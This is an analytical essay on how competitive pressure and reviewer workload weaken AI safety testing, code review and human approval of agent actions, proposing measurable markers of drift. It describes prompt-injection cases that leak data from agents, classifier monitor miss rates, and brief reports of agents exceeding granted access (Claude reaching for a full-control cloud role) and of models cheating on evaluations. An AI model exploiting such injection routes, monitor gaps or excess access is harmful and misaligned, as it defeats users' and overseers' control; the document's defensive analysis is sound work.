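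Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

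A winner could also suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For players who make the same choice throughout, the rules imply these expected earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
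| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who both choose Unsafe have slightly higher expected earnings than two who both choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, they do much worse than two Safe players, but a player who expects a rival to choose Unsafe still does better by choosing Unsafe too. The rules also reward tiny leads. In a nine-round game with a 90% maximum, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe takes a 10% risk and raises their expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

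Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more cautious in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Players' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict their behavior either. In the 10% group, the Unsafe share was 64%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. After they adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

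The rival's last move was a better predictor. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. For someone otherwise equally likely to pick either option, that means a 70% chance of choosing Unsafe instead of 50%. This estimate may be too high, because in the preregistered model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the comparable effect was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance.

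The effect in the paper's title is narrower than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who had fallen behind were more reckless. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After players had themselves chosen Unsafe, those in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these findings about rivals and position as exploratory.

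The experiment makes it plausible that people match a rival's shortcuts even without pressure from investors or managers. It provides little evidence of how large the effect is in a company, where safety staff, lawyers and customers all influence decisions and far more than a few pounds is at stake. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment also cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. That would require a comparison group of people developing alone.

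### Testing time, release pace and investors

The best-known field evidence is a *Financial Times* report from April 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report cited eight people familiar with the matter and described less thorough testing with fewer resources. GPT-4 went through six months of testing before its release in 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* recounts that testers had days for the newer o3 model because OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", a tester says in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

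This is about the most direct public evidence of the efficiency gradient, because insiders named rivals as the reason for the shorter testing. But it is only two data points, and the six months may describe GPT-4's whole testing period, while the days describe how long particular testers had o3. Testers can also do more in a day with automated tests.

More recent reports concern access more than testing time. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.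 Better access is valuable, but the public can't tell from it whether testers now get more days before a launch.

AI companies release new models in quick succession. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was setting benchmark records in September 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about two months later. At that pace, a six-month test would finish after the next model had come out. But short gaps can also mean that each model changes less and needs less testing, so the pace alone doesn't prove that testing got worse.

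Companies watch each other. Amazon introduced its automatic approval feature for Kiro eight months after Anthropic previewed auto mode, and some safety frameworks let a company adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release. But Amazon also had a separate reason for the change, because its own data showed that users rarely refused a request.

Investors add to the pressure. In September, Mills (2026) wrote in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic would need to keep improving their models to justify the valuations at which they planned to go public. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and notes that customers can switch to cheaper models with freely available weights.

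Anthropic listed on 19 November, and after the first day of trading it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). At that value, a delayed launch that lowers the share price by 1% costs shareholders $17.5 billion. An accident that lowers it by 10% costs them $175 billion, so a 10% chance of such an accident would cancel the gain from avoiding the delay. A listing therefore makes both delays and accidents more expensive. It is too early to say which affects Anthropic's testing more.

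Experts consider the overall competitive pressure dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. Of the 24 risks the panel rated, competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

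On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organizations and governments continued as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic countermeasures, their estimate fell to 10% or less, while their estimates for five other risks stayed above 10%.

Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The survey's definition of competitive dynamics also covered races between states and described competition as raising the risk of unsafe releases, so the experts could say how bad that would be but had little opportunity to answer that competition improves safety.

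### When competition rewards safety

Customers have reasons to avoid an agent that deletes their files or leaks their data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition can produce too much safety research as well as too little, depending on how the returns on safety research compare with those on other research. Safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident.

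Exposure can reverse the incentive to cut testing. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers drop an unsafe developer's products once they learn of its behavior, and it earns nothing. Suppose the same happens in the two-company example, and customers discover cut testing 40% of the time. If only one company cuts testing, it now expects 48 instead of 80, which is less than the 50 it would get by testing fully. If its rival cuts testing, the company expects 52 from testing fully and 42 from cutting. Testing fully earns more in both cases, even if accidents cost nothing.

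Competition can also spread good practice. Altman made his pledge on outside evaluators after Anthropic made a similar one. Liability also encourages good practice by raising *L*, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so others would still bear part of the losses from the largest accidents.

These forces work best on failures that are common and easy to notice. A business customer can tell within weeks that an agent breaks its software, but it has no practical way to tell whether the seller skipped a test for a rare failure that might harm thousands of people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the same distinction and argues that leading AI companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, which brings only distant returns while they face immediate pressure to race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that companies may have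 some profit motive to make AI safe but warns that racing can distort it.

Customers also pay for speed and convenience, and they may see a safeguard as a defect. Competition therefore probably improves some kinds of safety work and reduces others. An agent can become more reliable in daily use even as its maker spends less time looking for rare failures that could be disastrous.

### Measuring the net effect

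To find out how competition affects safety work, researchers would need records of how long testing lasted for each release, how many staff hours and how much computing power it used, and which problems remained unresolved at launch. They would also need the original test plan, because a cut from thirty planned days to twelve after a rival's announcement is better evidence of pressure than a plan for twelve days from the start.

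*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to make the time allowed for safety testing easier to verify. A company would file a short digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then wait a fixed period before using that version internally for anything but safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Even without a mandatory wait, the filing would give outsiders a starting date that the company could not change later.

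Researchers could use rivals' surprise launches as a natural experiment, comparing how long a company tests releases shortly after such a launch with how long it tests other releases of similar size. If testing was repeatedly shorter after surprise launches, competition would be the likely cause. Researchers could then plant known faults in test versions to see whether shorter testing catches fewer of them. If testers catch the same share in half the time, the company's testing has become more efficient.

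The comparison should separate everyday failures from rare catastrophic ones, because an average could hide an improvement in one and a decline in the other. Sales records could show how often customers leave because of an incident, and how often because of price or a missing feature. Together with insurance claims and the cost of past incidents, these records would give rough values for the prize and *L*. The chance of a rare accident would remain the least reliable number in the estimate, and staff under pressure to launch have a reason to guess low.

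## How workload wears down testing, review and human approval

Even without rivals, a company would have more to check than its staff have time for. Each new model, tool or customer adds work for the people who test agents, review code and approve actions, without giving them more time. The pull toward less effort, called the workload gradient, leads them to reuse old tests and skim long code changes.

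Competition adds to workload by bringing releases closer together, so a company's records may not show whether competition or workload weakened its checks. But workload also limits testing where nobody gains from a faster launch. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has no agent to sell, yet its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases because of its limited capacity.

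### Testing models that outgrow the tests

Each option a company adds to its agent multiplies the number of configurations to test. Suppose it offers three models, four permission settings and ten tools that customers can switch on or off. That makes 3 × 4 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288 combinations, and one more tool doubles the number. No team can test them all, and the easy choice is to test the default settings and assume that the rest behave similarly.

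METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. The measurement takes about 1,000 runs, six for each task, which could in theory finish in a day. In practice, the equipment or the tasks often need fixing, and METR has to check whether the model got its score by cheating. Software flags some of the suspicious runs, and several people then review them. After an update in May 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

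The results are also less certain for stronger models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to show where the model would start to fail. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a 12-hour horizon would reach 96 hours in a year, and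 METR would need tasks that take an expert more than two working weeks. People have to attempt such tasks to measure how long they take. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, collecting an earlier, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years.

METR's trend is more robust than its measurements of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can therefore use the trend, but a team deciding how much freedom to give a particular model needs that model's horizon, which is less certain.

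AI can't yet take over the hardest part of this work, which is designing new evaluations. METR asked models to do it, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. METR's troubles are only indirect evidence about the companies' own test teams, which can start before a model is public. But those teams also have to test whether an agent behaves safely, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

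### Code review at eight times the volume

AI companies also have to check their own software, including the safeguards around their agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, the typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for AI-written code at his company in April. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but someone is supposed to read them. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would need a full working day to read eight times as much code.

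Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) calls review a bottleneck and reports customers' complaints that engineers only skim many pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. Anthropic now has a team of AI agents review nearly every pull request, though a human still has to approve it. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Unless most of the new comments are trivial, human reviewers had been missing many problems.

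OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also reviews every internal pull request. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that engineers who use Codex complete about 70% more pull requests. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose product, about a million lines of code, was written entirely by Codex under the direction of three engineers at first and seven later. Human review is optional, and agents do almost all the reviewing. The team lets few checks hold up a change because, Lopopolo writes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

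Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produced code more slowly. His reasoning seems sound for an internal product with a few hundred users, but it doesn't apply to mistakes that nobody can undo, such as leaking a password or deleting a customer's only copy of a database.

There is little public evidence on how much automated review misses. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a retrospective test on the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. This was a hard test, because the company's checks at the time had missed all of these bugs. Catching a third would be a real gain, but other reviewers would still have to find the rest.

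Figures from other companies suggest that the load is still growing. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams adopted more AI. The developers completed more work, but code churn, which measures how much code developers soon rewrite or delete, rose by 861%. Some of that may be harmless experimentation, but it still adds to the code that needs checking. Trębacz argues in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that people's ability to verify code must grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. She also warns that developers at OpenAI can come to rely too much on the AI reviewer, in which case the human approval that follows adds little.

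### Approving by habit

Users who approve an agent's actions one prompt at a time face the same problem. Anthropic says permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. In August it reported that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% it gave earlier, though it may have measured the two rates differently. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything out of habit. Plans leave more room for differences of taste, which may explain part of the gap. People may also pay more attention to plans because each one covers a whole task and they come up less often.

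Users also reduce the number of approval prompts themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Only 5% allowed every command outright, but another 43% had rules for programming languages such as Python, which permit almost anything in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A user may write a rule for one task, but it keeps removing prompts from every later task, so a company could also treat the settings it finds in use as a measured limit.

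The best evidence on attention comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding study in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

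These testers faced no competitor or launch deadline, which makes the study unusually useful for separating the effects of workload from those of competition. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because about 83% approved the command even early on. They may have cared less about code that wasn't theirs, failed to recognize the danger, or already been in the habit of approving. People might well be more careful with their own files, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Even so, the study gives little reason to rely on a person's approval of the fiftieth prompt of the day as a safeguard.

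When most security alerts turn out to be harmless, the people who respond to them are similarly tempted to let a suspicious run continue, because that takes less effort than stopping it.

### When nobody has time to spare

One overloaded reviewer is a limited problem as long as somebody else has time to catch the mistake. *Going Solid*, by Cook and Rasmussen, describes what happens to a hospital when nobody has that time. In nuclear power slang, a steam boiler "goes solid" when it fills completely with water. It is manageable while it contains both water and steam, but suddenly becomes hard to control once it is full.

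A patient at a large American hospital could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One recovery bed held a patient waiting for an intensive care bed, which was occupied by a patient waiting for a bed on a regular ward. The patient in that ward bed was waiting for a relative to take him home, so one late relative could hold up an operating room. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. In another case, staff had fallen into the habit of starting operations before an intensive care bed was free, and they cancelled one after the patient was already under anesthesia.

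Something similar could happen at a company that ships agents. Suppose a release is waiting for a tester who is busy investigating an incident, and the investigation needs an engineer who is reviewing a backlog of code that another team's agents wrote overnight. A few spare hours in everyone's schedule would absorb the delay, but without them the backlog can shorten a safety test in a department that doesn't know about it. A company that announces a launch date before testing has finished takes the same risk as the staff who started the anesthetic early.

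Cook and Rasmussen expect an organization's practice to move in larger and more sudden jumps once it has lost its spare capacity. In the release example, a company with a true margin of 10 points could survive swings of 5, but swings of 15 would take it over the boundary, even though its average position might look the same in both cases.

Staff can then protect themselves in ways that hide the problem. Cook and Rasmussen describe hospital units that claimed a free bed was being cleaned, or overstated how ill their patients were in order to get more nurses. Managers can't see how close the hospital is to trouble, and its finances may even improve because the fixed costs are spread over more patients. A test team with every hour booked can look efficient for the same reason. AI companies don't publish how many spare hours their testers and reviewers have, so the comparison is plausible but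 unconfirmed.

New technology does not necessarily restore the slack. Cook and Rasmussen cite a "law of stretched systems", under which every system operates at its capacity and people stretch any improvement until the system is at capacity again. They warned that information technology might push the accident boundary outward without making hospitals safer, if staff also moved the limit of what they considered acceptable. Automated review could likewise fail to make agent deployments safer if companies accepted more risk because of it.

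### When automated review widens the margin

Auto mode's classifier does well compared with a tired human. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and it did not block a smaller share in longer sessions. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model did the grading. Within Anthropic, the classifier once stopped Claude from issuing deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

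Removing tired humans from routine approvals can therefore increase the actual safety margin. The effect depends on how many of the agent's blind spots the automated checker shares, whether the company knows how much the checker misses, and what people do with the time they save.

Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of a second check. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If the second check misses half of the actions that the first one misses, 5% get past both.

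Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of this for the classifier and human approval. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. Human approval was therefore less effective on the commands that the classifier missed, where it was most needed. Some commands may look harmless to both people and the classifier, and if the study used only a few different commands, one or two of these could account for the gap.

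The overlap between the classifier and the agent, which are both Claude models, may matter more. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't persuade it to make a bad decision, but this doesn't help when both models would misjudge a situation in the same way. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. An overeager agent makes much the same mistake. The overlap is greater in Lopopolo's team, where Codex writes the code, the tests and the reviews.

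Anthropic has published several miss rates for the classifier, including one from attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety startup.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands in the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |

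The first two rates are older than the others, and the classifier has changed since. The 17% comes from the most realistic cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic reports how often engineers reject its code reviewer's findings, which doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses.

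Pressure to reduce workload can also affect how an automated check is configured. The fast first stage of the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. This accepts more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions, which may be the right choice, since users who get too many false alarms might switch the classifier off. Outsiders can see the tradeoff only because Anthropic published both rates. The company concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

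People already use some of the time that auto mode saves to produce more. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that have adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed.

Enough extra work would cancel auto mode's safety gain, and a rough calculation gives two estimates of how much. If auto mode lowers the rate of serious harm in every session as much as the flagged sessions suggest, from 6.3 to 2.4, total harm returns to its old level when people run 2.6 times as many sessions. Based on the testers' much worse record, canceling the gain would take nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. On either estimate, a 25% increase leaves most of the benefit, but on the first, someone who goes from one session to four would lose all of it.

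The same engineer returns to manual approval for work that affects other teams, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who reject 39% of plans evidently have some attention left for larger decisions, so they could put the time they save into those. Anthropic has published how much more code they ship, but not how much more time they spend on the decisions they still make.

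## Choosing limits for an AI agent and tracking movement toward them

A company can't measure pressure or fatigue directly, but it can measure some of their effects, such as the number of safety checks it skipped before a release or the number of agent actions that nobody reviewed. If the company sets a maximum for such a number in advance, that maximum can serve as the kind of visible limit that Rasmussen's work suggests.

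Each marker discussed here applies to a single agentic feature, such as an assistant that reads a user's email, opens attachments and sends replies. The capability thresholds in safety frameworks apply to a whole model, so a feature could gain a new permission every month without the model getting any closer to a threshold.

### From a harm to a number

To choose a marker, a company starts by identifying a harm. For the email assistant, one serious harm would be leaking private files. An attacker could cause this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent follows as if they came from its user. For the files to leak, the assistant has to read the planted instructions, follow them, have access to the files, and send them without anyone stopping the message. The company can measure or estimate each condition.

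Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant handles 10 million tasks a month and meets planted instructions in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 tasks a month. Half of these attacks reach an account with private files, and 90% of outgoing messages get no effective review. If the assistant always obeyed the planted instructions, 450 attacks a month would succeed. To average no more than one leak a month, the company therefore needs an assistant that obeys them at most 0.22% of the time (1 in 450). This limit has to change when the feature does. For example, if the company connects more accounts, so that every attack reaches private files, the limit falls to 0.11%.

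Testing against such a low limit takes many attempts. If *n* independent attacks all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.22%, they would need about 1,350 attacks with no successes.

The company should write down the limit, how it will be measured and who is responsible for it before seeing any results. Suppose a test a week before launch finds that 0.4% of attacks succeed, which is over the limit. Staff may argue that the test attacks were unusually clever, or that a fix is nearly ready. They may be right, but if the company loosens the limit whenever a result reaches it, the limit can't serve as a warning.

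The person making the decision also has to see the marker. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an "Elevated Risk" label that developers see on the settings screen when they give the programming agent Codex access to the internet, along with an explanation of what could go wrong. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it determines that better security has "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It has not set a numerical threshold for this, so if a label disappears, outsiders can't easily tell whether the feature became safer or the company got used to the risk.

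Auto mode in Claude Code has a small marker that meets all three conditions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the session returns to manual approval. If no user is present, the software ends the process instead. Because the limit applies only within a session, it would not reveal a slow rise in blocked actions across millions of sessions.

### Products with acknowledged weaknesses

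Companies often ship agents with weaknesses that they describe openly. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea of normalized deviance to this practice in a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that vendors treat a model's output as reliable although models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so vendors and customers relax or drop human oversight. Rehberger writes that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison 2025).

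Rehberger sees the products from outside and doesn't know how each company weighed the risk. A vendor that documents a weakness and restricts the feature may be behaving responsibly. Later changes to the products give some indication of whether companies became more or less cautious.

Microsoft began testing agents in Windows in late 2025. It warned in *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) that malicious text in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. This enabled it for all the computer's users, and agents could then get read and write access to six personal folders, including Documents and Desktop. By December, test versions of Windows asked for consent before an agent opened those folders, and users could set a different rule for each agent.

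Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced an early preview of tools that confine an agent to the files and network addresses a policy allows. GitHub's command-line agent already used them. The tools widen the safety margin for developers who adopt them. But Microsoft also noted research showing that language models are getting better at escaping such confinement, and it had planned but not yet released a stronger form of isolation.

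Google built its programming tool Antigravity on code it licensed from the maker of another tool, Windsurf, for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger (2025), in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, reported that flaws he had disclosed to Windsurf in May 2025 were still present when Antigravity launched that November. Some let planted instructions leak data and run commands. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* adds that the agent ran commands automatically under certain default settings.

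Google publicly listed the problems after researchers began reporting them. According to Willison (2025), it had flagged one such report as intended behavior. By April 2026, Google had patched another serious flaw (OECD, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched*, 2026). It let attackers run any code they chose, even in Secure Mode, the setting meant for cautious users.

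OpenAI tested its browser agent, Atlas, with automated attacks to find weaknesses before criminals did. It acknowledged in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its users. In February 2026, OpenAI added risk labels and Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off or limits features that could leak data. It extended Lockdown Mode to personal accounts in June.

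OpenAI then scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says Atlas's abilities were moving into ChatGPT and Codex, with support for several tabs, downloads and account logins. The protections improved, but the agent can also access more, so the net effect on the true margin is unclear.

The AI company Cognition renamed Windsurf to Devin Desktop in June 2026, according to Real Python's *Devin Desktop*. Its older agent, Cascade, is still available, but new tabs open with a different agent that uses the configuration files of Cognition's command-line tool, according to Zuplo's *Devin Desktop, legacy Cascade agent*. By default, that tool prompts the user before it changes files or runs commands. These prompts can limit the damage from planted instructions if people read them.

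Anthropic moved away from human approval, which it considers less effective than its classifier. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans.

All these companies added protections, which counts against the idea that they simply got used to the risk. But neither Microsoft nor OpenAI named a rate of successful attacks at which it would withdraw a feature. Without such a number, a company can fix individual flaws for years and still not know whether the feature as a whole is moving toward the safety boundary.

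### What each marker misses

No single measurement covers the whole path to an accident. The table lists six that a company could collect for one agentic feature.

| Marker | Harm it helps prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Default permissions | The agent acts harmfully without asking | Settings that users choose later; tools the rule doesn't cover |
| Tools and accounts reachable | One mistake spreads widely | How powerful each account is; access gained during a task |
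| Share of actions no one reviews | Nobody stops a harmful action | Careless review; growth in the total number of actions |
| Success rate of planted malicious instructions | An attacker takes over the agent | New kinds of attack; the agent's own mistakes |
| Checks waived per release | A fault that a planned check would catch reaches customers | Checks nobody planned; checks done badly |
| Days of testing | Testers run out of time to find a rare fault | What testers did with the days; how much the product changed |

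Default permissions are easy to track, but many users don't keep them. According to Cognition's manual, for example, the default mode asks before every file edit, though the company expects people to spend most of their time in a mode that approves edits automatically.

Default permissions can also have exceptions. Microsoft's workplace agent Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes how opening such an email could leak data to an attacker, because the email could load images from outside websites. Antigravity's Secure Mode had a similar gap. A researcher quoted by CyberScoop explains that its checks missed calls to one built-in tool because the tool ran before the checks applied. A company that tracks default permissions should therefore also list every action that can bypass them.

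The number of tools and accounts an agent can reach is a poor measure of the damage it could do. An agent with administrator rights to one cloud account could do more harm than an agent that can read twenty calendars. Isolating an agent doesn't solve this. Anthropic runs its agent Cowork in a temporary environment away from the user's computer, but notes that this doesn't limit what the agent can do with access the user has granted. An agent's access can also grow during a task. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account before a classifier blocked it.

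To measure the share of actions no one reviews, a company has to define what counts as review. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, since people can inspect and undo those edits later. A company could reasonably count these edits separately from outgoing emails. The share also depends on the mix of users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The overall share can therefore rise as customers gain experience, even if the company changes nothing. The risk may still be rising, but the company would need to break the share down by user experience to understand why.

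Tests with planted instructions come closest to measuring a harm directly. Anthropic commissioned one from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time when an automated reviewer checked the agent's actions, and 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access.

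If every attempt were independent, zero successes in 720 attempts would put the true rate for these attacks below about 0.4%. But attempts within one scenario may turn out alike. If they always did, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as 4%. Neither figure is low enough to show that the invented email assistant meets its limit of 0.22%. The attacks were also optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a determined attacker would optimize against the current one. The test used a specially built browser connection without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension, and OpenAI updated its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

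Waived checks and testing days measure the company's behavior rather than the agent's, so they can reveal pressure before customers are exposed. But they need context, because a release that only fixes spelling in a menu may need fewer checks, and a team that automates its tests may need fewer days. The number of waivers can also change late, as it did in Dulac and colleagues' model of NASA. A company would do best to track at least one marker of its own practice and one of the agent's behavior, since either can worsen while the other looks stable.

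### Krasnovsky's method for observing drift

Once a company has several markers, it has to decide which limit it is approaching and whether a change in the numbers reflects a change in practice. Krasnovsky (2026) offers a method for this in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*. His example is software that retries failed requests. Retries resemble the small, useful adaptations in Rasmussen's model because one more attempt may rescue a request, but many extra attempts together can overload a system.

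The method first describes the system's state by counting several kinds of event and expressing each count as a share of the total. It also records the total, because the shares alone don't show whether activity has grown. If 10% of an agent's actions go unreviewed and the agent becomes twice as active, the share stays at 10% while the number of unreviewed actions doubles.

The next step is to find which way the system is moving, either by comparing its latest state with the previous one or by using a smoothed average of recent changes. Krasnovsky also keeps a fixed reference point to show how far the system has moved in total. He measures movement as logarithms of ratios, so that a rise from 1% to 2% counts as a larger change than a rise from 50% to 51%.

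The method then extends the latest direction in a straight line to find the first limit ahead and the distance to it. Suppose that last month people reviewed 35% of an agent's actions, a classifier reviewed 56%, and nobody reviewed 9%. This month the shares are 30%, 60% and 10%. The company wants people to review at least 15% and allows at most 20% to go unreviewed. Measured in percentage points instead of Krasnovsky's ratios, if the same changes continued each month, human review would reach its limit in three months and unreviewed actions would reach theirs in ten, so a manager who tracked only the unreviewed share would miss the nearer limit.

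Krasnovsky stresses that the distance is conditional and does not forecast when a system will reach a limit. The direction and speed may both change next month.

His simplest formula may be the most useful for a company. If *ρ* is the limit and *r* is current practice, the written margin is *m* = *ρ* − *r*. Any change in the margin is then

Δ*m* = Δ*ρ* − Δ*r*,

the movement of the limit minus the movement of practice. Suppose a company allows teams to waive 20% of planned checks, and they waive 10%. A year later the limit is 30% and teams waive 16%. The written margin has grown from 10 points to 14, because the limit moved by 10 and practice by 6. A dashboard that displays only the margin would show an improvement although practice has loosened. Under the old limit, the margin would have shrunk to 4.

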